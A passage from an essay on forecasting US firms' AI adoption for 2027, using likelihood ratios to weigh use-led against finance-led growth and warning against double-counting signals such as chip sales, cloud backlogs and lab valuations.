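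A small rise in the adoption rate is slight evidence against use-led growth, which should produce a larger rise. The likelihood ratio stays near 1 because existing adopters can use AI more without changing the adoption rate, and because the estimated rate varies a little by chance.

The price rise has the highest ratio because it tests the explanations directly. The ratio is below 10 because contracts keep some customers until renewal, and start-ups can cover the increase with investors' money.

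The probability of use-led growth would be 39% if all four ratios were at the low end of their ranges, and 95% if all four were at the high end. The result also depends on the starting odds. A forecaster who began at 2 to 1 against use-led growth would end at 73%.

The evidence in December 2026 is weaker than in the example. Capital expenditure has risen, which gives a ratio of 1.1. Net revenue has also risen, but OpenAI's sales have been flat since early October and growth in the two labs' combined revenue has slowed, so 1.5 is more appropriate than 2. The Census rate rose by 4.8 points in the six months to October, more than firms had expected in the spring, which might justify 1.2. Nobody has observed a clean price rise, so the fourth ratio is 1. The product of the four ratios is 1.98, which gives odds of about 2 to 1, or a probability of 66%.

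### Counting the same money more than once

Multiplying ratios is correct only if each observation adds information beyond the earlier ones. Forecasters of AI most often break this rule with chip sales, cloud backlogs and lab valuations.

Suppose investors buy $20 billion of new shares in a lab, raising its valuation. The lab uses the money to sign a contract with a cloud company, whose backlog grows. To deliver the computing, the cloud company orders chips, and the chip maker reports higher sales. A forecaster reads three news stories over six months, each about a different company, gives each a likelihood ratio of 2 and multiplies them to get 8. Starting from even odds, the forecaster arrives at a probability of 89%.

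All three stories followed from the investors' decision. The correct calculation asks how much each observation adds, given the ones before:

combined ratio = ratio(valuation) × ratio(backlog, given the valuation) × ratio(chip sales, given both)

Once the lab has the money, it will almost certainly rent computing whether use is strong or weak, so the second ratio is close to 1. The cloud company will then need chips either way, so the third is also close to 1. The combined ratio is therefore about 2, which gives a probability of 67%. If the cloud company also had other customers waiting, the backlog and the chip order would each add a little evidence, with ratios of perhaps 1.2 and 1.1. The combined ratio would then be about 2.6, and the probability 73%.

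Even a ratio of 2 is generous for the first signal. A forecaster who gave each of the three signals a ratio of 1.1 would make a smaller error by multiplying them, because the product is only about 1.3. Counting the same evidence repeatedly causes the largest errors when forecasters already overrate each piece of it.

The four observations in the earlier example overlap too. A lab that raises prices and keeps its customers will report higher revenue, so part of the revenue growth is the same evidence as the price rise. If the likelihood ratio for revenue growth is lowered from 2 to 1.3 to account for this overlap, the probability drops from 84% to 77%.

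Forecasters can check whether signals overlap by tracing each one back to the payment or decision behind it. Three government and press reports of internet traffic in the 1990s all relied on one company's estimate, and a lab's funding round can similarly appear in three companies' accounts. A second signal that would not have been surprising after the first should hardly change the forecast.

The table lists the main signals and their timing relative to use by firms and households. The last two columns show how far an unexpected change in a signal should move each forecast, assuming the forecaster has not already counted another signal that depends on the same money.

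| Signal | What it measures | Who funds it | Timing | Diffusion forecast | Capability timeline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip sales | Computing that will soon be running | Cloud companies' cash, lenders, investors | One or two quarters before the chips run | Very little | Moderately, for growth beyond 2.5-fold a year |
| Capital expenditure | Chips, buildings and power, some not for AI | Mostly profits from older businesses, plus debt | Up to a few years ahead | Very little | Moderately, for models two or more years away |
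| Cloud backlogs | What labs and others have promised to buy | Labs' future sales and fundraising | Often years ahead | Very little | A little |
| Lab valuations | What investors expect | Investors | Often years ahead | Hardly at all | Very little, unless the investors have seen unreleased models |
| Labs' net revenue | What labs keep of customers' payments | Mostly end users, partly start-ups' investors | Weeks behind for run rates, months for filed accounts | Moderately | A little, since it helps fund later computing |
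| Token counts | Text that models process | Subscribers, advertisers, investors and the labs | Almost no lag, but companies publish irregularly | A little, after allowing for longer tasks | Hardly at all |
| Payment records | Share of businesses paying for AI | The businesses, some of them venture-backed | About a month behind | Moderately to strongly | Hardly at all |
| Census adoption rate | Share of firms using AI at all | Not recorded | 18 days behind | Strongly | Hardly at all |
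| Price rise without lost customers | Whether use survives at a higher price | The customers | Up to a year behind, until contracts come up for renewal | Strongly | A little |

A change in the Census rate should move the forecast for the end of 2027 more than anything else in the table, because that rate measures the quantity being forecast.

### From odds to a forecast

To use the probabilities, we need a forecast of adoption under each explanation. If growth is use-led, we can keep the fitted curve's forecast of 37%. If growth is finance-led, we can plausibly assume that investors grow cautious during 2027 and the pace of adoption halves, from 8 percentage points a year to 4. The rate would then reach about 30%. It would probably not fall below today's 25%, because most firms that already pay for AI spend little on it.

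| Probability of use-led growth | Calculation | Forecast for the end of 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% (even odds) | 0.50 × 37 + 0.50 × 30 | 33.5% |
| 66% (evidence in December 2026) | 0.66 × 37 + 0.34 × 30 | 34.6% |
| 84% (the four illustrative observations) | 0.84 × 37 + 0.16 × 30 | 35.9% |

Strong evidence about who is paying changes the forecast by only two or three points. Fourteen months is short compared with the time firms take to adopt or abandon software, and the two explanations imply a bigger difference in how much firms will spend on AI than in how many will use it. The same probabilities would matter far more to a forecast of the labs' revenue at the end of 2027, or of adoption in 2030.

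The central forecast is that 35% of American firms will report using AI at the end of 2027, with an 80% chance that the figure falls between 29% and 42%. The rate would reach about 30% if growth continued at half the recent pace and about 44% if the pace doubled. Doubling is possible, since the pace more than tripled in 2024, but it would have to begin almost immediately. The range is a judgement that also has to allow for the choice of ceiling and for chance differences of about half a point between surveys.

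The forecast range does not allow for another rewording of the survey question. The 2025 rewording raised the measured level by more than six points in two months, nearly the distance from the central forecast to either end of the range. If the Bureau rewords the question again and the level jumps, the forecaster should start a new series and widen the range.

### What would reverse the forecast

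Some observations would overturn the view that growth is probably use-led, and others would change the adoption figure directly. The most useful ones, with the dates when they should appear, are:

- Microsoft's results in late April 2027. They will cover the first full quarter in which small businesses pay by default for extra use of its Copilot assistant. A fall in Copilot users would be a price rise that did lose customers. A ratio of one-third would take the odds from 2 to 1 in favour of use-led growth to 3 to 2 against.
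- Anthropic's accounts for the first quarter of 2027, which should appear by mid-May. Sales of $20 billion or less would mean no growth since October, and OpenAI's stall would then look general. Replacing the revenue ratio of 1.5 with 0.5 would also turn the odds to 3 to 2 against.
- Ramp's monthly index. If the share of its businesses paying for AI is below September's 55.9% by the spring of 2027, more of them will have stopped paying than started. Its customers are ahead of the average firm, so they may also reach a ceiling earlier.
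- The Census release due on July 15, 2027. On the central path, the average of the latest six surveys would be about 31%. An average below 28% would match the halved pace and should lower the forecast to about 30%. An average above 33% should raise it to about 40%.
- The quarterly results of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, from late January 2027. If these companies cut their capital expenditure and the Census rate still rises by about two points a quarter, that would be strong evidence for use-led growth, since adoption would have kept its pace after the money behind the building shrank.

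Either of the first two results alone would lower the adoption forecast only from about 35% to 33%, even though it would reverse the judgement about who is paying.
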